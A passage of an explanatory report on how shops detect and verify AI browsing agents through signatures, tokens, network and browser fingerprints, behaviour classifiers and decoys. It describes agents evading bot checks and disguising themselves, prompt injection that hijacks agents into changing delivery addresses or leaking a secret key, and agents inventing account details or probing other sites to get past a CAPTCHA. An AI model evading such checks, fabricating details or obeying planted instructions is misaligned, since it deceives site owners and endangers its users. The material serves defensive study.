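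Even a single product may sign only some of its requests. Maynard reports that OpenAI's Dots sign requests from OpenAI's cloud browser but not those from a user's own computer. OpenAI's help page confirms that the cloud browser signs requests, though it discusses ChatGPT Work and doesn't mention Dots. Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* confirms that users can give Dots access to their computers. Of these sources, only Maynard reports that requests from those computers are unsigned.

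An operator might avoid signing requests on customers' machines because, if it put its private key on all of them, any customer could look for the key and copy it. The operator could sign the requests on its own servers instead, but the customer's computer would first have to send it the details of each request.

A signature may also identify an agent less precisely than the shop expects. Fingerprint's *How to Detect ChatGPT Dots* reports that OpenAI signs requests from Dots with the same identity as those from ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's help page also puts ChatGPT Work's cloud browser under that name, and says that at launch this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. Dots can sign in with passwords from a password manager, and American Plus subscribers can let it make purchases, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. A shop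 that admitted "ChatGPT Agent" because it could only browse may now be admitting an agent that can buy things. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents that they want websites to tell apart.

### Should a signature be the route to access?

Maynard thinks websites should require agents to verify themselves to gain access. A signature is much harder to imitate than the traffic patterns shops mostly use to recognise agents now. It also gives the shop a stable identity to which it can attach limits and a record of past behaviour. If unsigned agents couldn't check out, their operators would have a good reason to start signing. Signing takes little technical work, because an operator needs only a domain and a key, with no prior agreement with each shop.

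The main objection is that this favours large providers. Anyone can publish a key, but the shop has to decide which keys to trust, and it is more likely to trust chatgpt.com than a domain it has never heard of. The draft deliberately doesn't define how an operator earns trust, so much of that decision may fall to security vendors. Under OpenAI's instructions for Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, website owners select an entry already in the vendor's catalogue, so a new operator would first have to get into those catalogues. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a standard format for operators to describe their agents. That may help newcomers introduce themselves, but the shop would still have to decide whether to believe the description.

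Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and lets websites track that person. OpenAI's signature doesn't have this effect, because many customers share it. People who run their own agents would therefore have to give up more privacy than ChatGPT users to get the same access.

Akamai and Cloudflare, where Meunier works, both sell bot verification, so they have a commercial interest in signatures. But Maynard would still leave the catalogue open to unsigned agents. The objection is much weaker if an unsigned agent can reach the checkout another way, for example by having the customer confirm the order on her phone. That works for an operator of any size, and it gives the shop better evidence of what she wants.

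### Did the customer give the agent access?

The operator's signature doesn't prove that the customer gave the agent access to her account. Shops usually verify this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing her password. The agent sends her to a page on the shop's site, where she logs in and sees which permissions the agent is requesting. If she agrees, the shop returns a one-time code. The agent's software exchanges this code for an access token, which the agent then attaches to its requests.

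The shop decides what each token permits. It could issue one that lets the agent ship orders to saved addresses but not add new ones, so even a hijacked agent couldn't send the shoes to an attacker's house. It can also cancel the token without making the customer change her password.

This only works if the shop offers OAuth and the agent uses it. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an assistant that first tries a login the user has saved, then a connected password manager, and finally asks the user. The shop then receives an ordinary login. It can't give the agent fewer permissions than the user unless it can tell them apart, and the user may have to change their password to cut off the agent's access. Maynard reports that Chase has told customers not to give their credentials to third parties.

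An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. An extension, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a key. The agent creates a key pair and proves to the shop that it has the private key. The shop issues a token that contains a digest of the public key. With every request, the agent signs a short statement containing the method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token. The shop checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the token. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce a valid statement.

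A thief who controls the agent's machine can make it sign DPoP statements for him, and he can copy the key if the agent keeps it in an ordinary file. Special hardware can prevent him from copying the key, but he can still use it while he controls the machine. The DPoP statement also doesn't cover the body of the request, which normally contains the delivery address.

Checking a signature on every request takes computing time, so a shop might check one and then issue a session cookie. This loses some of the signature's protection, because a thief could steal the cookie and use it. Meunier and Major say that such a session should not outlast the signature or allow more than the signature covered.

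A key-bound token shows that someone who was logged in as the customer approved certain permissions, and that the caller can use the right key. It doesn't show that the customer wanted this particular order. A token with a £100 limit allows any order within that limit, even one the customer never asked for.

### Did she want this order?

Some newer schemes for agent payments give the merchant more information about the customer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) builds on HTTP Message Signatures. According to Akamai, Visa authenticates the agent, and the protocol passes the customer's identity and payment information to the merchant in a JSON Web Token, a standard format for signed data. KYAPay, a protocol from the payments company Skyfire, requires an agent to register and then send each request with a token that can identify the person behind the agent.

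Akamai argues that if a shop knew who the user was, it could block one person who misuses an assistant without blocking everyone else who uses it. But identity and payment details don't show what the user told the agent to do, so a hijacked agent could send the right customer's identity and card details with the wrong address.

In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google published in September 2025, the customer herself signs statements called mandates. If she is present for the purchase, she signs a cart mandate, which sets out the final purchase, including the items and the price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate, which sets limits such as the kind of product and how long the permission lasts. The shop can compare the order with the mandate and reject it if they don't match.

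A cart mandate that includes the delivery address is close to the single-order token that Hardy's remedy would require. If a planted review leads the agent to change the address after she signs, the order no longer matches the mandate. If the change happens before she signs, she has to notice it herself. It helps if her phone displays the cart directly, because a hijacked agent could leave the address out of its summary.

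An intent mandate offers less protection. Suppose a shopper signs for "running shoes under £90, this week" and leaves the agent to buy them. The agent could choose the wrong shoes, or send them to the wrong address if the mandate doesn't specify one, and the order would still match what she signed. Adding conditions would close these gaps but leave fewer decisions to the agent.

Mandates also apply only to payments. An agent that adds a new delivery address today without buying anything doesn't need one.

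## What can the server learn from a single visit?

Many requests reach the shop without a signature, a key-bound token or a mandate. The caller still has to open a connection, agree on encryption and send headers, and if it uses a browser, it usually runs the page's scripts too. At each step, the shop can collect data about the caller's network and software.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how much a server can learn from a single visit. They set up ten honeypots, websites that exist only to record visitors, and put anti-bot defences on nine of them. They sent 12 tools to the sites. cURL, wget and Scrapy fetch pages without a browser, while Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer let a script control one. The other six were web agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. Most of the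 agents had to post a short message through a form and report a new code that the page generated for each visit. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers launched 1,449 visits, including 40 they made themselves as a human baseline, and got usable data from 1,383.

### The source address and its network

The server records the caller's source address when the connection opens, and it can look up which organisation runs the network that address belongs to. Commercial services also label addresses, for example as belonging to a data centre or having a record of abuse.

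Agents on the researchers' own machines used the same network as the human visitors, so the IP address couldn't distinguish the two. ChatGPT Agent always came from Cloudflare's network, and the labelling service placed 88% of its addresses in data centres. BrowserUse's cloud version used 35 networks and Skyvern used 34, and the service placed only 2% and 1% of their addresses, respectively, in data centres. Both companies advertise residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary household connections.

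An order from a home connection may come from almost anyone. A defence that relies on IP addresses alone can fail badly. Fayolle and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode blocked only known data centres. Their visits came from a university, so it let cURL through even though the User-Agent field identified it as cURL.

### The TLS handshake

The caller and the server next set up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The caller first sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports (cipher suites) and the optional features it wants (extensions). The caller's TLS library writes this list, so it reflects the software and not the person or model using it. According to APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023), a program written in Go, Python or Java will probably have the same fingerprint as other programs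 in that language.

JA4 is a standard way to condense a Client Hello into a short fingerprint. An earlier method, JA3, kept the extensions in the order the caller sent them. In early 2023 Chrome began shuffling them, so the same browser could produce a different JA3 fingerprint on every connection. JA4 sorts the lists first, so shuffling doesn't change the fingerprint. Web server software can compute JA4 fingerprints with an add-on such as Apache Traffic Server's *JA4 Fingerprint Plugin*.

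*Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a Cloudflare article by Bocharov and Martinetti, explains the JA4 fingerprint of what was then the latest Chrome on Linux: `t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862`. The first part means that the caller connected over TCP (`t`), supports TLS 1.3 (`13`), named a domain (`d`), listed 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions (`1516`), and asked to use HTTP/2 (`h2`). The middle part is a digest of the sorted cipher suites. The last part is a digest of the sorted extensions and the caller's signature algorithms.

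The server records both the JA4 fingerprint and the source address, but the caller can influence both. It can change its JA4 by using software that copies a browser's handshake. Bocharov and Martinetti accept that fingerprints are easy to spoof and change often. Some Cloudflare customers blocked an unfamiliar JA3, then found that it belonged to a new browser release.

### Measuring how well a fingerprint identifies a tool

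Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 different JA4 values. People using one version of Chrome produced three of them, because Chrome sometimes uses a newer transport called QUIC instead of TCP and adds an extension when it resumes an earlier session. To find the values that point to a particular tool, the researchers looked for ones that were common in its visits and rare in everyone else's:

V-score = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

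The score is 1 if the tool always produces the value and no other tool ever does. It is 0 if the tool never produces it, or if all the others always do.

BrowserUse's cloud version produced the same JA4 fingerprint in 126 of 128 visits, or 0.98. About 9% of all other visits also had it, so the second factor is 0.91 and the V-score is 0.98 × 0.91 ≈ 0.89. All of these matching visits came from BrowserUse's stealth mode, which the researchers counted as a separate tool. If they had counted the two modes as one tool, the score would have been about 0.98.

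That is weaker evidence that the visitor is BrowserUse than it sounds, because this JA4 is the same one that Bocharov and Martinetti printed for ordinary Chrome. It looked exclusive to BrowserUse because the people in the experiment used Chrome 144, which sends a slightly different list of TLS extensions. A V-score measures how rare a value is only among the visits in the experiment, and a shop customer with an old browser might well send the same handshake.

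Cloud agents are often easy to recognise from the handshake because their provider runs many copies of one setup. ChatGPT Agent sent the same JA4 every time, and no other tool sent it. Agents on a user's own computer are much harder to recognise. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, and OpenClaw controlled the Chrome already installed on the machine. In both cases Chrome writes the Client Hello, and its contents don't depend on whether a person or a model chose the page. The most common JA4 of each agent also appeared in human visits, and their V-scores were only 0.53 and 0.52.

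Even a real difference between handshakes may describe the machine and not the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents through the same seven pages 30 times each. Most of the handshakes began with the same `t13d1516h2`. The clearest difference was that BrowserUse and Skyvern listed the AES encryption method first, while the other four listed ChaCha20 first. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, picks the order according to whether it can use hardware support for AES. The same agent could therefore switch groups if its operator moved it to another machine. (A shop that stores only JA4 values wouldn't notice, because JA4 sorts the list.)

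### What the headers give away

Once the connection is encrypted, the caller sends its request and headers. The caller supplies this information itself, but a browser fills in many headers automatically by fixed rules, so the shop can check whether the headers are consistent with each other.

One of these headers, Accept-Language, lists the user's preferred languages. APNIC calls its absence a clear sign of a bot. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents never sent it, but BrowserUse and Skyvern sent it with every request, so its presence is little evidence that the visitor is a person. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents also gave their browser's name as HeadlessChrome, which is Chrome running without a visible window.

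AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, sent contradictory headers in 93% of requests. Its User-Agent header usually named Microsoft's Edge browser, while a newer header that also lists the browser's brand named HeadlessChrome. BrowserUse avoided that mistake, but 89% of its requests broke the rules for the Sec-Fetch headers, which browsers use to indicate what a request is for and where it originated. For example, a request can't be labeled both as fetching an image embedded in a page and as not triggered by any page.

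Some of these rules may be too strict. Kang and colleagues count a request to open a page as a violation if it lacks the header that marks a user's click. But a normal browser also omits that header when a script on the previous page opens the new one, as some checkouts do after a payment.

They also report that every agent changed the order of its headers almost every time it opened a page, and suggest that this is part of the agent's reasoning. That seems unlikely, because the browser normally writes the headers and the language model never sees them. The recording software may have caused the changes, since the test server was written in Go, whose standard library doesn't preserve header order.

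A classifier could hardly tell the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents apart by their handshakes and headers. Kang and colleagues suspect that the agents shared infrastructure. All three models may instead have been driving the same browser setup, since developers who use such models directly often supply the browser themselves. In either case, the shop would have identified a browser configuration that an attacker could also run.

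### What a script can read in the browser

Once the page has loaded, the shop's script can ask the browser for details such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. These client-side signals are the most detailed data from a single visit, apart from typing and mouse movements, which take longer to collect.

The most direct sign of automation is the `navigator.webdriver` setting, which tools such as Selenium normally switch on. Other signs come from the way providers run their agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) observes that agents' fingerprints are much more uniform than those of people, whose machines and settings vary widely. In Fayolle and colleagues' data, for example, ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Skyvern always reported 32 cores, but BrowserUse's cloud machines reported anything from 2 to 64.

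Permissions were useful for every tool. A browser can report whether it would allow, refuse or ask about access to features such as the microphone, location and notifications. BrowserUse refused most of these by default, while most queries to ChatGPT Agent's browser failed. Claude for Chrome and Skyvern gave responses closer to those of the human visitors.

An agent running in the customer's own browser can also inherit her cookies. Claude for Chrome did this in the experiment, and at least one of its visits carried the same identifier as a human visit. If the customer in our example used it to order the shoes, the shop would receive her usual address, handshake and cookie.

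The script might still find differences between her visits and the agent's, but they could be accidental. The screen size most characteristic of the human visits was 2560 × 1440, while for Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw it was 1920 × 1080. All of these visits came from the same two computers, so the researchers may have had a larger monitor connected when they browsed by hand.

### When the layers disagree

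A caller can change almost any one of these values, but the others then have to match it. Crawl4AI's default setup often reported Chrome 135 on Windows when it was running Chromium 145 on Linux. The shop's script can catch this by reading the browser's version through a separate interface and comparing it with the User-Agent field.

The shop can also compare the User-Agent field with the network data. Every packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one. APNIC gives the usual starting value as 128 for Windows and 64 for Linux, Macs and phones. If the User-Agent names Windows but the packets arrive with a counter of 50, they probably started at 64 and came from another system. Handshakes allow a similar check, since a Python script with a Chrome User-Agent will normally send a Python library's Client Hello.

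A mismatch shows that something altered or relayed the request, but not necessarily that the caller is hostile. Some company networks and antivirus programs decrypt web traffic to inspect it, then open a new connection to the website. The shop receives Chrome's headers with another program's handshake, even though the customer has done nothing unusual.

Such checks help explain why the "stealth" modes of some agents made them easier to detect. Crawl4AI's stealth mode identified the browser as a much older version, made up a referring page, and reported a permission status that doesn't exist. Each change hid something, but no real person's browser would have all three. With stealth mode on, Crawl4AI failed two defences that it had passed without it, but passed one that it had failed.

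BrowserUse's stealth mode had almost the same handshake and browser features as the normal cloud version, but it connected from data centres instead of through residential proxies. The labelling service marked 98% of its addresses as abusive. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the switch was a mistake or a choice.

Disguise doesn't always backfire. OpenClaw's source code mentions reducing the traces of automation, and OpenClaw passed every defence in the study.

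An honest operator may also have good reason to disguise an agent. Zychlinski built a website that showed people normal documentation but showed any agent it detected a request to prove its identity with a secret key from the user's machine. The attack worked against Cursor, a programming assistant, with each of the three models he tried. He recommends that developers vary their agents' fingerprints so that hostile sites can't detect them. This would also make the agents harder for honest shops to recognise, and more harmless visits would show signs of evasion.

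### CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work and Cloudflare's tools

A server can also give the visitor a test. A CAPTCHA is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Prosopo's can require the visitor to solve a puzzle or click a button, while Google's reCAPTCHA v3 invisibly scores signals such as cookies and cursor movements. Cloudflare's Turnstile also examines the browser in the background. Anubis uses proof-of-work, in which the visitor's machine must solve a small computing problem before the page opens.

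Fayolle and colleagues tested each of these on a separate site. On another site, they combined Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode with its Block AI Bots setting, which blocks known AI crawlers.

| Tool | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare's two settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, wget, Scrapy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |
| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
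| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| BrowserUse, normal | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| BrowserUse, stealth | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
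| Crawl4AI, normal | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Skyvern | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Two further sites relied on older measures. One had a robots.txt file, which is a request for automated visitors to stay away, and the other blocked visitors whose User-Agent field named a known bot. Only Scrapy failed to get past these, because it obeys robots.txt by default. The last two sites combined several defences. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 got through both, so they passed everything in the study. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on the puzzles.

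Anubis stopped only the tools that didn't use a browser. Its proof-of-work test checks whether a machine can run a calculation, and any agent with a full browser can do that. The test makes bulk visits more expensive, which helps against someone copying a million pages. It won't deter an agent that places a single order, because the calculation costs very little compared with running the model.

Prosopo's CAPTCHA stopped the most agents, but the researchers' count of "blocked" attempts includes 20 in which Claude for Chrome refused to try it, citing rules against circumventing checks meant for humans. Skyvern sometimes responded to the same CAPTCHA by going to Prosopo's own website and trying to open an account with invented details. A shop using this CAPTCHA would turn away an agent that follows such rules and might admit one that ignores them and can click the button.

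Turnstile kept the page in verification until ChatGPT Agent gave up or tried something else, including visiting the other honeypots to look for a way in. It never refused the agent, so a customer whose assistant got stuck like this would probably think the shop's checkout was broken.

### How well did a classifier do?

Fayolle and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to identify the source of each visit. They left out visits from tools without a browser, trained on 80% of the remaining 1,370 visits and tested on the rest. They repeated this ten times with different random splits. The table gives the average share of test visits that one type of classifier, a random forest, labelled correctly.

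| Data available to the classifier | Kind of evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JA4 | Server-recorded | 45.4% |
| Source address and network | Server-recorded | 59.6% |
| JA4, address and network | Server-recorded | 80.6% |
| Browser features and headers | Client-side signals and self-reports | 93.1% |
| Everything | Mixed | 99.3% |

The classifier did best with browser features and headers, the data that callers can most easily change. Its one notable confusion with that data was between BrowserUse's normal cloud version and its stealth mode. With only server-recorded signals, it identified the cloud agents perfectly but confused the tools on the researchers' own machines with one another.

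An accuracy of 99.3% means about two errors in 274 test visits. But the random split put visits from the same computers and software versions in both the training and test data, so the classifier was tested on setups it had already seen in training. Recognising a new version of an agent or an unfamiliar computer is harder, and several tools changed noticeably during the four months of observation. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold for other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

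The human baseline is the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers made the 40 human visits themselves, using Chrome and Firefox on two Linux machines with the same processor. On average, each test set would have contained about eight of these visits. None came from phones, Windows computers or Macs, which most of a shop's customers would use.

Kang and colleagues recruited 30 people and trained a classifier to identify the source of each visit. They scored it with F1, which is 1 when the classifier finds every visit from a source and never gives that label to a visit from another source. With full data from all seven pages, the classifier averaged 0.74 using the handshake and HTTP/2 connection settings, and 0.79 using the headers. Both scores were zero for the Gemini agent. After three requests, the classifier scored only a little over 0.6 using all the data together, so a shop that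 has to decide early in a visit would have much less evidence. They did not test an adversary who adapts to the detector.

Their classifier recognised people from the handshake with an F1 of 0.97. But to protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them all use the researchers' laptop, so the human handshakes in the two studies came from about three computers in total.

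## What does behaviour over a session add?

A connection handshake looks the same whether the agent is comparing shoes or about to change an address. Some of the agent's behaviour during the visit reflects its task as well as its software, and the shop can keep collecting this evidence until the agent places its order.

### What a website and an API can each observe

A website's script can record every key press, scroll and pointer movement to the millisecond. It can then calculate, for example, how long a visitor holds down each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. These signals come from the client, so a visitor who controls the browser can fake them. The server itself records which pages the visitor requested, in what order, and how long they paused between requests. The visitor can choose a different route or pace, but can't alter that record afterwards.

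An API or tool server can see the order and timing of the calls, the range of records they touch, any refusals, and the account's history, but not typing or scrolling. Suppose a customer's agent normally looks up one order a month. Today it requests two hundred invoices in numerical order, tries an administrator's function, is refused, and tries another. The server might reasonably allow any one of those invoice requests, but the whole sequence looks like someone exploring what the account can reach.

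### How agents type, scroll and click

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, spread over the three tasks. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus) and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. That should give 504 human sessions, but Wang and colleagues report 546 without explaining the difference.

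Few of the agents typed the way a person does. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole blocks of text. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux shortcut, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac. Claude for Chrome usually changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys.

Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus did press keys, but on average only 5, 10 and 1 milliseconds apart, respectively. The students' gaps were much longer and far more varied, and they often pressed a key before releasing the previous one. Skyvern typed at most the last 20 characters of a text and inserted the rest all at once.

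The typing rhythm a website records depends on more than the agent. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys, but the page registered gaps of about 5, probably because the busy browser processed key presses in bursts. A slower or faster machine might produce a different figure.

Agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus tended to go straight to the target element, which suggests they were reading the page's code. Other agents scrolled in short bursts, more like someone looking at one screenful after another. Pointer movement was the clearest difference between agents and people. The agents' pointers jumped directly to each place they clicked, while the students' pointers moved in continuous curves.

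### How well does the pattern carry over?

Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to a person, using 418 browser features, 50 behavioural features, or both. The results below are F1 scores. The first column of results comes from a random split in which the classifier had already seen sessions of every task. For the other columns, they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

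| Data | All tasks seen in training | Forum unseen | Shopping unseen | Flights unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser features | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.9994 corresponds to about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions. But behaviour depends heavily on the page. Booking a flight involves date pickers and many short form fields, which the other two tasks mostly lacked, so the classifier was tested on actions that weren't in its training data. A shop could avoid some of this problem by training on its own checkout, though it would have to collect new data after a redesign. The scores average over all eight classes, so the drop could come from mistaking one agent for another as well as from mistaking people for agents.

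The combined scores decline less but, as in the Fayolle study, the classifier was trained and tested on the same machines. Wang and colleagues found that local agents' browser features mostly reflected the machines they ran on, so these features would probably help less on a customer's own computer.

Speed matters too, because the shop has to decide before it ships the shoes. Scores levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of data and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so a shop relying on behaviour alone would reach its best judgement around when the agent places its order.

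None of these agents was trying to pass as a person. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type with individual key presses and not to paste. Only Claude for Chrome switched from inserting text directly to pressing keys, with gaps of less than a millisecond. Those gaps are still far shorter than a person's, but one sentence in a prompt was enough to change the agent's typing pattern. An operator who wanted to hide an agent could also add realistic delays and pointer movements. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race of this kind but didn't test it.

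### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also ran the seven agents through the same tasks with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots switched on. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots and had probably identified itself. Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude for Chrome and Comet kept working in the local browser. ChatGPT Agent also finished its tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests under the name ChatGPT-User. The Fayolle study also found that Cloudflare's free settings let most agents through.

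The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven agents, but it had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of them on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls had no such training, and they mainly look for bots that Cloudflare already knows. Based on this test, a shop shouldn't expect those controls to keep browsing agents out. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products, so the results reveal little about how well those work.

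### Which agent is it?

Kang and colleagues' classifier correctly identified every session from all six agents and the human volunteers using pointer movements, key presses and other page events. It could not reliably separate the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents by their network data.

The test pages made this easier. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The last page showed its confirmation after a delay, and the Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern agents skipped that page in all 30 of their runs. The classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could learn a good deal from these omissions, which an ordinary checkout wouldn't necessarily produce.

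The same study provides a rare test of behaviour that the server can record by itself. Using only the timing of requests, its classifier averaged an F1 of 0.85 over complete visits. Claude's requests were fast and regular, while ChatGPT's came in bursts with long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds. But the F1 for people was 0.54, the lowest of any group. Timing was also of little use early in a visit, with an average F1 of about 0.3 after the first few requests. A shop that blocked visitors based on timing alone could turn away many human customers.

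Agents with the same name can behave differently. ChatGPT Agent pasted text on Wang and colleagues' website, but the ChatGPT agent that Kang and colleagues tested typed character by character. The two teams used different versions and different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the browser.

### Which model is it?

A shop might also want to know which model is making the decisions, since some are much easier to hijack than others. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model from behaviour alone. They had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon through one harness, Midscene.js. A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, and they calculated 41 features from these records.

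The highest reported F1 score was 96%, for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task. The most useful features measured timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

The average falls quickly when the classifier meets unfamiliar conditions:

| Test conditions | Average F1 | Rough chance level |
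|---|---|---|
| Same task, website and harness | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| Another task on the same website | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Another website | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| Another harness, with six models | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |

A classifier trained on Midscene.js did no better than guessing when the same models ran in Browser Use. One trained on Browser Use and tested on Midscene.js did slightly better than guessing on the shopping task but not on the Wikipedia one. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81. A shop could do this if it knows which harnesses its visitors use and can collect examples from each. Training the classifier takes about three seconds, but gathering the original data took around three days and cost $2,890 in model fees.

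The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred. It was poor at detecting models missing from its training data, and in three of the four tasks it did worse than chance at recognising Seed-2.0-Lite as new. Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that the visitor is already known to be an agent.

Adding random delays to disguise the models badly weakened a classifier trained on normal sessions, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the accuracy by relying more on where and what the models clicked. A standard set of browsing instructions had a similar effect, cutting the classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.44 on the shopping task with four models. Retraining raised the score to 0.96.

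Lugoloobi and colleagues present this mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile website could identify the model and then show it an attack known to work on it. The benefit to the shop is modest, because the risk of a hijack also depends on the operator's safeguards.

### Signs of harm in a sequence of calls

All three studies aim to identify who or what is visiting. A hijacked agent keeps its usual harness and model, so it will probably type and scroll much as it did before. To detect the hijack, the shop has to look at what the agent does with the account.

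Rassul and Rashid offer some evidence that this can work. Besides the detector described earlier, they trained a classifier on 30 features of an agent's tool calls, including how many tools it used, whether they read or changed data, and whether the agent gathered information before making a change. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.996, and still reached 0.990 with no false alarms when it was trained on tool calls from OpenAI's models and tested on those from Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

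These figures overstate how well the method works, because the examples of hijacking were sessions in which the agent had set off one of the researchers' traps. A less obvious attack might leave a different pattern. The classifier also had a record of the agent's calls to all its tools, whereas the shop receives only the calls made to its own server. If an agent reads a malicious email and then changes an address at the shop, the shop has a record only of the address change.

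Repeated refusals are weaker evidence of abuse than they seem. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) ran small language models against a mock records service. In one trial, the agents got the version number wrong and sent 90 data export requests to an address that didn't exist. An honest agent could leave the same trail, so what the server refused matters. Attempts to open 90 other customers' orders would be much harder to explain as a mistake than 90 requests for a missing page.

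Comparing behaviour with the account's past also flags harmless changes, such as the first time a customer buys a gift or uses an assistant. If the shop can tell her authorised agents apart, it could keep a separate history for each and compare an agent's visits with its own earlier ones rather than hers.

### Decoys

A decoy is something that no legitimate task requires, such as a link that people can't see, a record for a customer who doesn't exist, or a password that opens nothing. A tool server can also add a fake tool to the list it offers. The shop can use decoys without learning what normal behaviour looks like, because it treats any interaction with one as evidence of snooping.

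Rassul and Rashid added three fake tools to an agent's tool list, one of them named `export_all_user_data`, and combined them with planted credentials and the lists of approved values described earlier. These measures raised an alarm in 25.8% to 36.5% of attack attempts, depending on the model. Most of the other attempts had failed anyway. The measures raised an alarm for 117 of the 129 attacks that agents using GPT-4o-mini obeyed, and for all 125 that agents using GPT-5-mini obeyed. The paper elsewhere records no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, so "obeyed" apparently includes agents that started to follow an instruction but never achieved the attacker's goal.

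The fake tools accounted for a minority of these alarms and caught nothing with Llama 3.3. They were surprisingly hard to avoid, though. Some attacks warned the agent that a particular tool was a trap, and agents still called the fake tools 87 times. An attacker who uses only real tools and approved values triggers no alarm.

Where a decoy is placed matters as much as how it is designed. In Ghifiardi's first test, the records service had a real flaw, a debugging page that revealed a working key. He also left a fake backup file and a fake internal API nearby. The attacking agent ignored both, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

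He then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one and ran 60 sessions with another small model:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker exported records | Sessions in which the server cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Fixing the flaw prevented the theft, and the decoy added no further protection in this test. However, the decoy did identify the attacking client, so the server could block that client from everything else. The test used small models attacking a single artificial service, and Ghifiardi had told them where to look.

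*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (USENIX Security 2025), presents CHeaT, the system of network traps mentioned earlier. According to Ghifiardi, CHeaT also hides valuable assets and plants bait, and it tailors its traps to language-model agents that probe for weaknesses.

### Hidden text

Some decoys are instructions that only a language model is likely to follow. For example, a page might contain an instruction, in invisible text, to open a particular URL. Few people would see it, so a visit to that URL suggests that a model followed the instruction.

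According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two research teams introduced this method in late 2024. One team used hidden instructions to make attacking agents reveal themselves, and the other used them to make the agents sabotage their own work. Both approaches rely on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train models to resist, so the method may mostly catch poorly protected agents.

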